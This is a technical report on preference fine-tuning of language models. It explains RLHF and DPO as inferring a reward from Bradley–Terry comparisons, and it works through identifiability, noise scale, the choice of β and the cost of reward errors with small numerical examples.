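# Preference fine-tuning as reward inference: identifiability and sample efficiency

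## Preference data, reward models and two ways to read fine-tuning

Preference fine-tuning is a stage in training large language models in which developers adjust the model using pairs of responses to the same request, with one response in each pair marked as better. Two other stages usually come first: pre-training, in which the model learns to continue text from a large collection of documents, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to answer requests by imitating example answers. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes preference fine-tuning as largely a matter of style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Many developers now add a further stage of training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

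Two methods dominate the literature. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate network to score responses, then trains the language model to produce responses that score well. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), skips the separate network and trains the language model on the comparisons in one step. Both methods assume that the judgements reflect a hidden numerical score, the reward. Under this assumption, fine-tuning resembles recovering a hidden quantity from noisy comparisons, a problem statisticians have worked on since the 1920s. It is less obvious how much comparisons can reveal about the reward, or whether this matters to a developer who only wants a well-behaved model.

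### Prompts, responses and comparisons

A user gives a language model a text prompt, x, and the model returns a text response, y. The model builds the response from tokens (words or pieces of words), and at every step it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A language model is therefore a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. In reinforcement learning, such a distribution is called a policy, and π(y | x) is the probability that the policy π produces response y to prompt x. Fine-tuning changes these probabilities. It starts from a fixed model, the reference policy π_ref.

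The data are comparison records, each made up of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response. Liu, Shi and Sun's survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check a recent source. The annotator preferred the second response. The comparison record shows only which response the annotator preferred, not how much better it was or whether the annotator was rewarding the name or the advice.

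Researchers have practical reasons for collecting comparisons rather than detailed scores. In early experiments for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and tests on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Comparisons are noisy too. When the team themselves picked the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

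According to Lambert, the annotator in most popular open datasets for DPO and related methods is a strong language model rather than a person, though the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. The amount of preference data used has also grown. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) used 33,000 prompts to train its reward model, and the open Tülu 3 recipe (2024) used about a million preference pairs.

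### The Bradley–Terry model

Learning a reward from choices requires an assumption about how the one produces the other. Let r(x, y) be a number for how good response y is as an answer to prompt x, and let r* be the true reward, the one that generates the annotators' choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

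The difference inside the brackets is the reward gap, which the logistic function σ turns into a probability. A gap of zero gives 0.5, a large positive gap gives a probability close to 1, and a large negative gap gives one close to 0. Annotators therefore pick the better response more reliably as the gap widens, but never with complete certainty. Each additional unit of reward gap multiplies the odds of picking the better response by e, about 2.72.

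From here on, the report uses a small example with one prompt and only three possible responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. The reference policy is uniform, so it gives each response with probability 1/3. The rewards of A and B differ by 1, so annotators prefer A to B with probability σ(1) = 0.731. The same holds for B over C. The rewards of A and C differ by 2, so annotators prefer A to C with probability σ(2) = 0.881.

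So in about 27 of every 100 comparisons of A with B, the annotator picks B, the response with the lower reward. These minority choices are useful because their rate indicates the size of the reward gap, whereas knowing that A usually wins establishes only that A is better.

Bradley's 1982 review *Paired Comparisons* credits the mathematician Ernst Zermelo with first proposing the model, in 1929, for chess tournaments. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their version in 1952. Bradley's interest came from taste tests, where responses are subjective and judges tire if they assess many samples at once. In one of Bradley and Terry's examples, two tasters compared roast pork from pigs on three different diets.

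*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the same formula to modern machine learning. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots or Atari games and chose the better clip, typically within three to five seconds. A neural network fitted a reward to the choices while a second network learned to maximize that reward. The researchers likened the fitted reward to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Two years later Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models.

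The name "true reward" is somewhat misleading, because r* is whatever explains the annotators' choices, including their shortcuts. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 comparisons to train models to summarise articles, and the models ended up mostly copying whole sentences from them. Annotators preferred the results even to reference summaries written by people, and the researchers suspected that some annotators looked for copied sentences as a quick check on accuracy. If so, a method that recovered r* perfectly would have recovered that habit too.

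### Choosing the reward that best explains the choices

The standard way to estimate the reward is maximum likelihood, which picks the candidate reward that makes the recorded choices most probable.

Suppose that annotators compare A with B 100 times and prefer A in 73 cases. If the gap were 0, each choice would have probability 0.5. If the gap were 1, each choice of A would have probability 0.731 and each choice of B would have probability 0.269. Multiplying the probabilities of all 100 choices shows that the data are about 59,000 times as probable with a gap of 1 as with a gap of 0. A gap of 3 makes the data less probable than either, because each of the 27 choices of B would have a probability below 0.05. The data are most probable when σ(gap) equals the observed share, 0.73, which gives a gap of 0.995, close to the true value of 1.

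For a dataset of n records, write y_w for the preferred response in a record and y_l for the rejected one. Products of many small probabilities are awkward to handle, so one works with logarithms and minimises the loss

L(r) = −(1/n) × the sum over all records of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

The reward that makes this loss smallest is the reward that makes the data most probable.

The example has only three numbers to estimate. Real prompts have far too many possible responses to estimate a separate number for each, so developers train a reward model. They take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single score for a prompt and response. Liu and colleagues explain that, in its simplest form, this score is a weighted sum of features that the network computes from the text, r(x, y) = η · φ(x, y), where φ is the list of features and η is the list of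 weights. Each list has 768 entries in the smallest version of GPT-2 and 8,192 in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA. Maximum likelihood then becomes an ordinary logistic regression, with the difference between the two responses' features as the input and the annotator's choice as the outcome. In practice, developers usually train the whole network, not just η.

Shared features let a reward model score responses that no annotator has seen, but those scores can be badly wrong when the responses are unlike those in the data.

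### The regularised value and the two stages of RLHF

Because of that weakness, developers do not simply train the language model to maximise the fitted reward. They also penalise it for moving away from the reference policy, and the usual measure of the movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, draw responses from the new policy, ask of each one how many times more probable it is under the new policy than under the reference policy, and average the logarithms of those ratios. As a formula, for a single prompt,

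KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the sum over all responses y of π(y | x) × log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

The divergence is zero when the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. It becomes large when the new policy often gives responses that the reference policy almost never gives.

The quantity that RLHF aims to maximise is the regularised value, averaged over prompts:

regularised value = expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

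β is the weight on staying close to the reference policy, so a larger β allows less movement away from it. The table illustrates this effect by comparing the reference policy with one that always gives A and an intermediate policy that gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Policy | Expected reward | KL divergence | Regularised value, β = 1 | Regularised value, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
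| Reference (1/3 each) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| In between (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 1.50 | 0.20 | 1.30 | 1.48 |
| Always A | 2.00 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 1.89 |

Always giving the best response is the best of the three policies when β = 0.1 but the worst when β = 1, because the penalty then outweighs the gain in reward over the reference policy.

Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid, and it encourages variety in the responses. In their experiments on writing style, it was also part of the task, because annotators judged only style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The right β depends partly on which reason applies. If the penalty only guards against a poor reward model, a better reward model should permit a smaller β. If it represents something developers want in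 its own right, β should stay the same however good the reward model becomes.

RLHF has two stages. In the first, developers collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them by maximum likelihood. In the second, the language model generates responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model to raise the regularised value, using the fitted reward in place of r*. The second stage uses reinforcement learning because responses are strings of discrete tokens, and ordinary gradient methods cannot differentiate through the sampling of those tokens. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update.

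The two stages use very different amounts of human effort. For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues got good results from 5,000 human judgements, while the second stage used two million generated responses without anyone having to read them all. Human judgements are expensive, so it matters how few a method needs. Rafailov and colleagues objected that the second stage involves training several models and generating text throughout. DPO avoids this by fitting the policy itself to the comparisons, using the policy's own probabilities, relative to those of the reference policy, as the reward.

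### Estimating a reward or searching for a policy

Preference fine-tuning can be understood in two ways. The first treats it as estimation, assuming that a hidden reward exists and that the comparisons are noisy measurements of it. Liu and colleagues take this view when they describe the reward as a latent utility inferred from paired comparisons, and the subtitle of the DPO paper, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", suggests that this view also applies to DPO. The statistical questions are then whether the reward is identifiable, meaning that unlimited data would determine it, and how quickly the error falls as comparisons accumulate.

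The alternative is to treat fine-tuning as a search for a policy that scores well. The reward model's accuracy then matters only as far as it affects behaviour. Much of the early experimental work judged success this way. Christiano and colleagues informally stated their goal as producing behaviour the human prefers while asking as few questions as possible, and where they knew the true reward, they checked how much of it their system obtained. Ziegler and colleagues ran a similar test with a sentiment classifier in place of the annotators. With 20,000 to 60,000 queries, their policy did nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's scores. Such tests measure the policy's score, so a reward model could pass one while being wrong about responses the policy rarely gives.

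The two standards can conflict even in the small example. Suppose that a reward model correctly gives A a reward of 2 but swaps the other two, giving B a reward of 0 and C a reward of 1. As an estimate, this is wrong because it ranks the worst response above the middle one. But with β = 0.1, the policy with the highest regularised value gives A more than 99.9% of the time under either set of rewards, so the mistake has almost no effect on the expected true reward. With β = 1, the best policy gives B or C about a third of the time, and the mistake lowers the expected true reward from about 1.58 to 1.42.

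The choice of standard also affects how one compares the methods. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that each maximum-likelihood reward corresponds to exactly one DPO policy, and that RLHF arrives at the same policy if it uses the same β. On that account, the two methods express the same estimate. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) nevertheless argues that they should not be expected to perform identically, and investigates when DPO performs better than, worse than or as well as RLHF. Both derivations assume that the model being trained can represent what it is supposed to learn, which a real network trained on a limited number of comparisons may not manage.

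## How DPO estimates a reward by fitting a policy

DPO merges the two stages of RLHF with a formula that gives, for any reward, the policy with the highest regularised value. The same formula can be inverted to give a reward for any policy, so DPO can fit a policy to comparisons just as one fits a reward model.

### The best policy for a given reward

Take a single prompt x and a reward r. The KL divergence is an average of log ratios, so the regularised value of a policy π is

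value(π) = the sum over all responses y of π(y | x) × (r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]).

The reward r(x, y) is the same as β log exp(r(x, y)/β), which allows it to move inside the logarithm:

value(π) = −β × the sum over all y of π(y | x) × log[π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β))].

This would be −β times a KL divergence if the denominators added up to 1 across all responses, as probabilities do. In general they add up to some other number, so divide each of them by their total:

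π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = the sum over all y of π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

Now π_r is a proper policy, and Z(x) is its normalising term. The regularised value becomes

value(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_r).

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is zero when π equals π_r and positive otherwise. So π_r is the best policy for the reward r, and its regularised value is β log Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues took this result from earlier work, including a 2007 paper by Peters and Schaal on robot control.

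In the example with three responses, the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and the reference policy is uniform. With β = 1, the factors exp(r/β) are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Multiplying each factor by 1/3 and adding the results gives Z = 3.70. Under the optimal policy π*, the probabilities of A, B and C are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Its regularised value is log 3.70 = 1.309, slightly above the 1.30 of the intermediate policy in the earlier table.

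The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior belief by the strength of the evidence to get an updated belief. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. They argue that the KL penalty gives fine-tuning a target distribution to approximate. Without it, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the reward were perfect. They conclude that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models, though they admit that the Bayesian view gives little guidance on practical choices such as the value of β.

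### From a policy back to a reward

Taking logarithms of the formula for π_r and rearranging gives the reward in terms of its best policy:

r(x, y) = β log[π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The first term on the right is easy to compute, because a language model gives the probability of any response. The second is hard to compute, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token responses.

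Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, the probability of a choice depends only on the reward gap between two responses to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), which therefore cancels:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β log[π_r(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log[π_r(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)].

This cancellation is what makes DPO practical. For any policy π, define the implicit reward as

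r̂(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

It is positive if the policy gives the response more probability than the reference policy does, and negative if it gives less. Because a response's probability is a product over tokens, the implicit reward is also a sum of log ratios, one for each token. Putting r̂ in place of r in the loss for reward models gives the DPO loss for n comparison records:

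L(π) = −(1/n) × the sum over all records of log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l)).

This is again logistic regression, now with the implicit reward gap setting the predicted probability of the annotator's choice.

Suppose β = 1 and, partway through training, the policy assigns probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to A, B and C. The implicit reward of A is log(0.5 × 3) = 0.405 and that of B is log(0.3 × 3) = −0.105. The gap is 0.511, which implies a probability of σ(0.511) = 0.625 that annotators will prefer A to B, but the true probability is 0.731. Training should therefore widen the gap until it reaches 1, when the policy assigns A 2.72 times as much probability as B.

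To compute the loss for a record, DPO needs only the probability of each of the two responses under the policy and under the reference policy. In the standard procedure, developers sample pairs of responses from the reference policy before training and have annotators compare the two responses in each pair. When Rafailov and colleagues had only comparisons of another model's responses, they first trained a model to imitate the preferred responses and used it as the reference policy, to reduce its mismatch with the model that had produced them.

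### Every class of rewards has one implicit reward

Rafailov and colleagues proved that, in principle, DPO can express just as many preferences as a reward model can. This holds even though a reward model can output any set of scores, while DPO's implicit reward has to come from a policy whose probabilities add up to 1.

"Direct Preference Optimization" puts two rewards in the same class if their difference depends only on the prompt, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x) for some function f. Rewards in a class have the same gaps between responses to the same prompt, so they predict the same choices and comparisons cannot distinguish them. They also have the same best policy, because adding f(x) multiplies every exp(r/β) for that prompt by the same factor, which the normalising term cancels.

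The theorem is that each class contains exactly one implicit reward. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward r in the class gives an implicit reward, because the rearranged formula shows that the result equals β log(π_r/π_ref). The result is still in the class because Z(x) depends only on the prompt. There is only one because if two policies π and π′ have implicit rewards that differ by f(x), then π′(y | x) = π(y | x) exp(f(x)/β) for every response y. Each policy's probabilities add up to 1, so exp(f(x)/β) must equal 1 and f(x) must be 0.

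In the example with β = 1, the optimal policy's implicit rewards are log(0.665 × 3) = 0.691 for A, −0.309 for B and −1.309 for C. This member of the class is the true reward minus β log Z, which is 1.309 here, so the gaps are still 1 and 1. C's true reward is 0, but its implicit reward is negative because the optimal policy gives C less probability than the reference policy does.

The proof assumes that β is positive, that the reference policy gives every response some probability, and that π can be any probability distribution over responses. The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy, because a neural network has a limited number of parameters, shared across all prompts, and may be unable to represent the policy that the theorem requires. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) addresses this problem. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) gives similar conditions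 under which RLHF and DPO produce the same policy: the reward model and the policy must be able to express the same set of rewards, and the policy class must contain the optimal policies.

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, derive the same log ratio without starting from the regularised value. They consider a dataset in which the preferred responses come from the reference policy and the rejected ones from another policy, π_l. The preference labels then follow a Bradley–Terry model exactly, with log(π_ref/π_l) as the reward. If this reward equals β log(π*/π_ref) up to a constant, where π* is now whatever policy the developer wants, fitting β log(π/π_ref) to the pairs recovers π*. They prove that no other form of reward does so. The condition is strict because it requires the source of the rejected responses to depend on π*, and their synthetic tests were constructed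 to satisfy it.

### What each training step changes

Training repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. For a single comparison record, that direction is

β × σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) × [∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x)],

where ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that raises the log probability of y fastest. The bracket therefore favours the preferred response over the rejected one. The factor σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) is a weight between 0 and 1, equal to the probability that the current implicit reward gives to the choice the annotator did not make.

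At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so all implicit rewards are zero and every record has a weight of 0.5. If the implicit reward later ranks a pair correctly by a gap of 4, the weight falls to 0.018, so the record has little further effect. If it ranks the pair wrongly by the same gap, the weight rises to 0.982.

The weight also determines where training stops. In the comparisons of A with B, annotators prefer A 73.1% of the time. Once the implicit gap reaches its true value of 1, each record favouring A has a weight of 0.269 and each record favouring B has a weight of 0.731. In every 100 comparisons, the records favouring A have a total weight of 73.1 × 0.269 = 19.7, and those favouring B have a total weight of 26.9 × 0.731 = 19.7. The records favouring B therefore cancel the push towards A, and the gap stays at 1 instead of growing.

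Rafailov and colleagues also tried a simpler method that raised the log probability of preferred responses and lowered that of rejected ones without this weight. When they asked the resulting model to summarise forum posts, it repeated the word "when" dozens of times. They attributed the failure to minimising the probability of rejected responses without constraint. A log probability has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing the simpler loss by making rejected responses ever less likely, whatever this does to the rest of the model's output.

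The weight does not guarantee that the preferred response becomes more probable. If the log probabilities of both responses fall by the same amount, the gap and the loss stay the same, and if the rejected response's falls further, the loss decreases. Won and colleagues describe this kind of fall, called log-likelihood displacement, as commonly observed.

### What β changes

In an ideal fit, the annotators' choices determine the reward gaps that DPO learns, and β affects only how far the policy has to move from the reference policy to represent them. The table gives the ideal result for the three-response example.

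| β | Probabilities of A, B and C | Implicit rewards | True reward minus implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 0.999, under 0.001, under 0.001 | 0.110, −0.890, −1.890 | 1.890 |
| 1 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.691, −0.309, −1.309 | 1.309 |
| 2 | 0.506, 0.307, 0.186 | 0.837, −0.163, −1.163 | 1.163 |

With β = 2, the policy gives A 1.65 times as much probability as B, compared with 2.72 times when β = 1. The implicit reward gap between them is still 1, because the log ratio is multiplied by 2 instead of 1. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

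The reference policy matters as well. Suppose that it gives A and B probabilities of 0.05 each and C a probability of 0.90. With β = 1, the optimal policy is then about (0.263, 0.097, 0.640). The implicit reward gaps are exactly right, yet the policy gives the worst response most often. In general,

log[π*(y_w | x) / π*(y_l | x)] = log[π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] + (reward gap)/β.

If the reference policy favours the rejected response strongly enough, the second term is too small to reverse the order. Here β would have to be below about 0.69 for A to overtake C.

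Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that such cases reveal a flaw in the derivation. In their view, it tacitly assumes that the optimal policy gives the preferred response the higher probability, and DPO and RLHF have different objectives when this is false. The algebra above doesn't need that assumption, because the Bradley–Terry model concerns reward gaps, and the implicit reward reproduces them whichever response the policy favours. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF also ends up favouring the rejected response in these cases, but they count this as its optimal trade-off between reward and staying close to the reference policy. DPO's optimal policy is the same, so it makes the same trade-off. Yang and colleagues are right, though, to warn that a low DPO loss is no evidence that the model usually gives the response people prefer.

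The difference appears in real training runs. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on about 64,000 pairs that GPT-4 had scored. With β = 0.1, the implicit reward ranked 71.8% of held-out pairs correctly, but the policy gave the better response the higher probability in only 49.5% of them. With β = 0.005, the figures were 76.6% and 70.4%. As the theory suggests, β affected the policy's ranking much more than the implicit reward's. A small β also made training less stable. The model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, rose from 14.0 at β = 0.1 to 16.3 at 0.01, then fell to 12.4 at 0.005. A second model, Tulu 2, did best at 0.02 and degenerated at 0.005.

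### How reward errors reduce the policy's value

The equation that identified the best policy also measures how much worse any other policy is. Take the true reward r*, with optimal policy π*. The highest possible regularised value is β log Z(x), so for any learned policy π,

value(π*) − value(π) = β KL(π ‖ π*).

The left side measures how much value the learned policy gives up, which is the quantity that matters if one sees fine-tuning as a search for a good policy. The right side is an estimation error, the distance between the learned distribution and the one that the true reward implies. The two readings of fine-tuning therefore share a measure of error, provided that the developer's goal is regularised value. In the example with β = 1, the policy that always gives A falls 0.408 short of the highest regularised value, and its KL divergence from π* is log(1/0.665), also 0.408.

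The equation extends from single responses to problems with many successive decisions. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) uses a version in which the divergence compares whole sequences of states and actions.

To see what an error in the reward does, suppose that the fitted reward is r* + Δ, where Δ(x, y) is the error for each response. The best policy for this reward is proportional to π*(y | x) exp(Δ(x, y)/β). For any two responses, the log of the ratio of their probabilities is then wrong by

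(Δ(x, y₁) − Δ(x, y₂))/β,

which is the error in their reward gap divided by β. An error that is the same for every response to a prompt has no effect. An error in a gap, however, shifts probability from one response to another, and the KL divergence from π* becomes positive. In the earlier case of a reward model that swapped the rewards of B and C, the divergence with β = 1 is 0.155, which accounts for the whole fall in expected true reward from 1.58 to 1.42.

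Small errors in the fitted reward cause only a small shortfall in value. With β = 1, the shortfall is 0.0042 if the fitted reward overrates A by 0.2 and is otherwise correct. Doubling the error to 0.4 raises the shortfall to 0.0160, nearly four times as much. As long as the error is small compared with β, the shortfall is roughly the variance of Δ under the optimal policy, divided by 2β. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) prove a bound that also covers larger errors in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*. They show that the shortfall is at most the variance of Δ divided by β, averaged over prompts, where the variance is over responses from a policy that is optimal for some blend of the true and fitted rewards. Liu finds the same pattern in the setting with many decisions, where the loss becomes quadratic once the error in the estimated values falls below β.

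The same reward error can cause a larger shortfall when β is small. Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely under the reference policy, but the fitted reward is 0.2 higher for one of them. With β = 1, the learned policy gives the overrated response 55% of the time and the shortfall is 0.005. With β = 0.1, it gives that response 88% of the time and the shortfall is 0.033. The effect is weaker when one response is far better than the rest, because the optimal policy then nearly always gives that response and errors about the others hardly matter.

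A policy can also fall short because training fails to find the best policy for its reward. Rafailov and colleagues tested for this with GPT-2-large and film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. At every level of KL divergence from the reference policy, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO, even when PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores. That version of PPO had no reward error, so its shortfall must have come from the optimisation. The experiment is a weaker test of reward estimation because the preferred response was always the one with the higher classifier score. The comparisons therefore lacked the noise that a Bradley–Terry fit needs to estimate the size of a reward gap.

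## What ideal comparison data reveal about the reward

Suppose annotators compare every pair of responses to every prompt an unlimited number of times, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. If these data leave something open about the reward, more comparisons of the same kind will not settle it. No real dataset comes close to this ideal, and pairs that nobody compares raise further problems.

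### Reward gaps are identifiable, but reward levels are not

A property of the reward is identifiable from a kind of data if any two rewards that would produce the same unlimited data agree on that property. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, use a looser definition, which requires only that the data determine a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, separate the question of which rewards fit the data from the question of whether all of those rewards give the same result in a particular use. If they do, the ambiguity is harmless for that use.

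Reward gaps within a prompt are identifiable. Unlimited comparisons of y₁ with y₂ give the exact probability p that annotators prefer y₁. The Bradley–Terry model sets p equal to σ(gap), and inverting the logistic function gives

r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂) = log[p / (1 − p)].

In the three-response example, annotators prefer A to B with probability 0.731, and log(0.731/0.269) is 1.

Only the gaps are identifiable. Suppose another reward r predicts the same choices and so has the same gaps as r*. Pick any response y₀ and let f(x) = r(x, y₀) − r*(x, y₀). Since the gap between y and y₀ is the same under both rewards, r(x, y) = r*(x, y) + f(x) for every response y. Conversely, adding any f(x) to r* leaves every gap unchanged. The data therefore determine the reward up to a shift that can differ from prompt to prompt. Rewards that differ only by such a shift form the same classes as in the DPO theorem.

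The rewards (2, 1, 0) fit the data for A, B and C, but so do (102, 101, 100) and (−5, −6, −7). With m responses to a prompt, the data determine m − 1 reward differences and leave an additive constant free. With three or more responses, there are more than m − 1 pairs, and the extra pairs test the model. The log odds of A over C must equal the log odds of A over B plus those of B over C. If annotators preferred A to C 95% of the time instead of 88.1%, the log odds would be 2.94 instead of 2, and no reward would fit all three pairs.

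### The scale comes from the assumed noise

The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't account for how careful the annotators are. If τ is their noise level, the probability of preferring y₁ becomes σ(gap/τ). The original model has τ = 1, and a larger τ moves the probability closer to 1/2.

When the noise level τ is unknown, the data determine only the ratio of the reward gap to τ. A preference rate of 73.1% fits a gap of 1 with τ = 1, a gap of 2 with τ = 2, or a gap of 10 with τ = 10. Knox and colleagues mostly leave out the noise level because changing it has the same effect as rescaling the reward. Setting τ = 1 fixes the unit in which the reward is measured.

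The rate of minority choices indicates the size of the reward gap between two responses, so annotators who never made mistakes would reveal only the order of the responses. Skalse and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry choices leave strictly less ambiguity about the reward than noiseless ones.

The sizes of the reward differences, which error-free comparisons do not reveal, affect the best policy. Such comparisons cannot distinguish rewards of (2, 1, 0) for A, B and C from (2, 0.1, 0), but with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the best policy gives B 24% of the time under the first and 12% under the second. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action earns 0 and a risky one is equally likely to lose 10 or win a prize. Annotators who compare outcomes without error rank the prize first, the safe result second and the loss last whether the prize is 9 or 11, but the gamble is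 worth taking only if the prize is 11.

Skalse and colleagues show that if an annotator judges gambles by their expected reward, enough choices between gambles determine the relative sizes of the reward gaps, even when the choices contain no noise. For example, if the annotator is indifferent between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C, B's reward must be halfway between the rewards of A and C. Ordinary comparison data don't include choices between gambles, so in preference fine-tuning, information about the relative sizes of the gaps comes entirely from the assumed noise.

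If the annotators' noise level is unknown but the same for every prompt, the reward gaps between responses are known up to a single scale factor for the whole dataset. If the noise level varies between prompts, each prompt has its own unknown factor, and only ratios of gaps within a prompt are identifiable. Suppose that annotators pick the better response 73.1% of the time both for an arithmetic question and for a request for a poem. The two gaps may be equal, or the gap between the poems may be three times as large and the annotators three times as noisy when they judge poetry.

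This uncertainty carries over to β. Under the optimal policy, two responses' log ratios to the reference policy differ by gap/β. DPO learns gap/τ instead of the gap, so under its ideal policy they differ by gap/(τβ). *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that multiplying the reward by c has the same effect as dividing β by c. An unnoticed noise level of τ therefore has the same effect as multiplying β by τ.

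If τ = 2 in the three-response example, annotators prefer A to B only 62.2% of the time, and DPO infers a gap of 0.5. With β = 1, it then produces the probabilities 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186, the same as β = 2 would give with the correct gaps. This policy has a regularised value 0.067 below the maximum. A developer who tries several values of β and keeps the best will correct for a noise level common to all prompts without knowing that level. But a single β cannot correct for noise that varies between prompts, because the policy will move further from the reference policy on prompts where annotators are more consistent, even if the true gaps are the same.

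### What the developer can still do

From here on, we assume the noise level is known and equal to 1, so the reward is undetermined only up to a prompt-dependent shift. This shift doesn't affect calculations that use only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, such as finding the optimal policy.

**A new β.** Suppose that a developer has the optimal policy π for one β and wants the optimal policy for another, β′. It is proportional to

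π_ref(y | x) × [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]^(β/β′).

In the example with β = 1, the ratios in the brackets are 1.996, 0.734 and 0.270. Taking their square roots, multiplying by 1/3 and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186, the correct values for β′ = 2.

**A new reference policy.** If the reference policy changes, the developer can find the new optimal policy by multiplying the new reference probabilities by the same ratios and rescaling. For example, if the new reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the optimal policy with β = 1 is (0.529, 0.292, 0.179). For a real language model, rescaling would require a sum over every possible response, so the developer would usually train again, but would need no new comparisons.

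**Sums of rewards.** Suppose that one group of annotators judges accuracy, with true rewards (2, 1, 0) for responses A, B and C, and another judges brevity, with true rewards (0, 1.5, 1). The sum is (2, 2.5, 1), so B is the best response overall. Each fitted reward has its own unknown shift, but the shifts add the same constant to every response's total, so the gaps between totals are correct. An unknown noise level, however, can make the ranking wrong. If the brevity annotators have τ = 2 and the developer assumes τ = 1, the fitted brevity rewards are (0, 0.75, 0.5) up to a shift. The sum becomes (2, 1.75, 0.5), which wrongly ranks A above B.

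Ideal comparison data reveal how much one policy improves on another. With β = 1, the optimal policy's expected reward is 1.575 and the reference policy's is 1, a difference of 0.575. Adding 100 to every reward raises these to 101.575 and 101, but the difference stays the same. A developer can therefore measure progress on a fixed set of prompts without knowing how good the responses are in absolute terms.

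### What needs more than comparisons

Implicit rewards do not reliably rank responses to different prompts. Suppose a second prompt has three responses, each with a true reward of 5. Annotators choose among them at random, so the ideal implicit reward of each is 0. On the first prompt, A has a true reward of 2 and an implicit reward of 0.691. Sorting all six responses by implicit reward would therefore put A first, above three responses whose true rewards are 3 higher. For the same reason, implicit rewards are a poor guide to which prompts a model handles badly.

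A separate reward model has the same problem. Its scores have some level on each prompt, but that level comes from the network and its training, because the comparisons don't constrain it. Rafailov and colleagues mention that earlier work normalised the scores to average zero for every prompt. In the example, this gives (1, 0, −1) for the first prompt and (0, 0, 0) for the second. This convention is convenient, but the normalised scores can't be used to tell which prompt has the better responses.

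Comparisons between responses to different prompts would supply the missing information. In the setting that Skalse and colleagues study, annotators may compare sequences with different starting points, which determines the reward up to a single constant shared by all sequences. In the example, annotators would prefer one of the second prompt's responses over A with probability σ(3) = 0.953, which would fix the level of one prompt relative to the other. But it is hard to know what annotators mean when they say that a poem is better than a piece of arithmetic.

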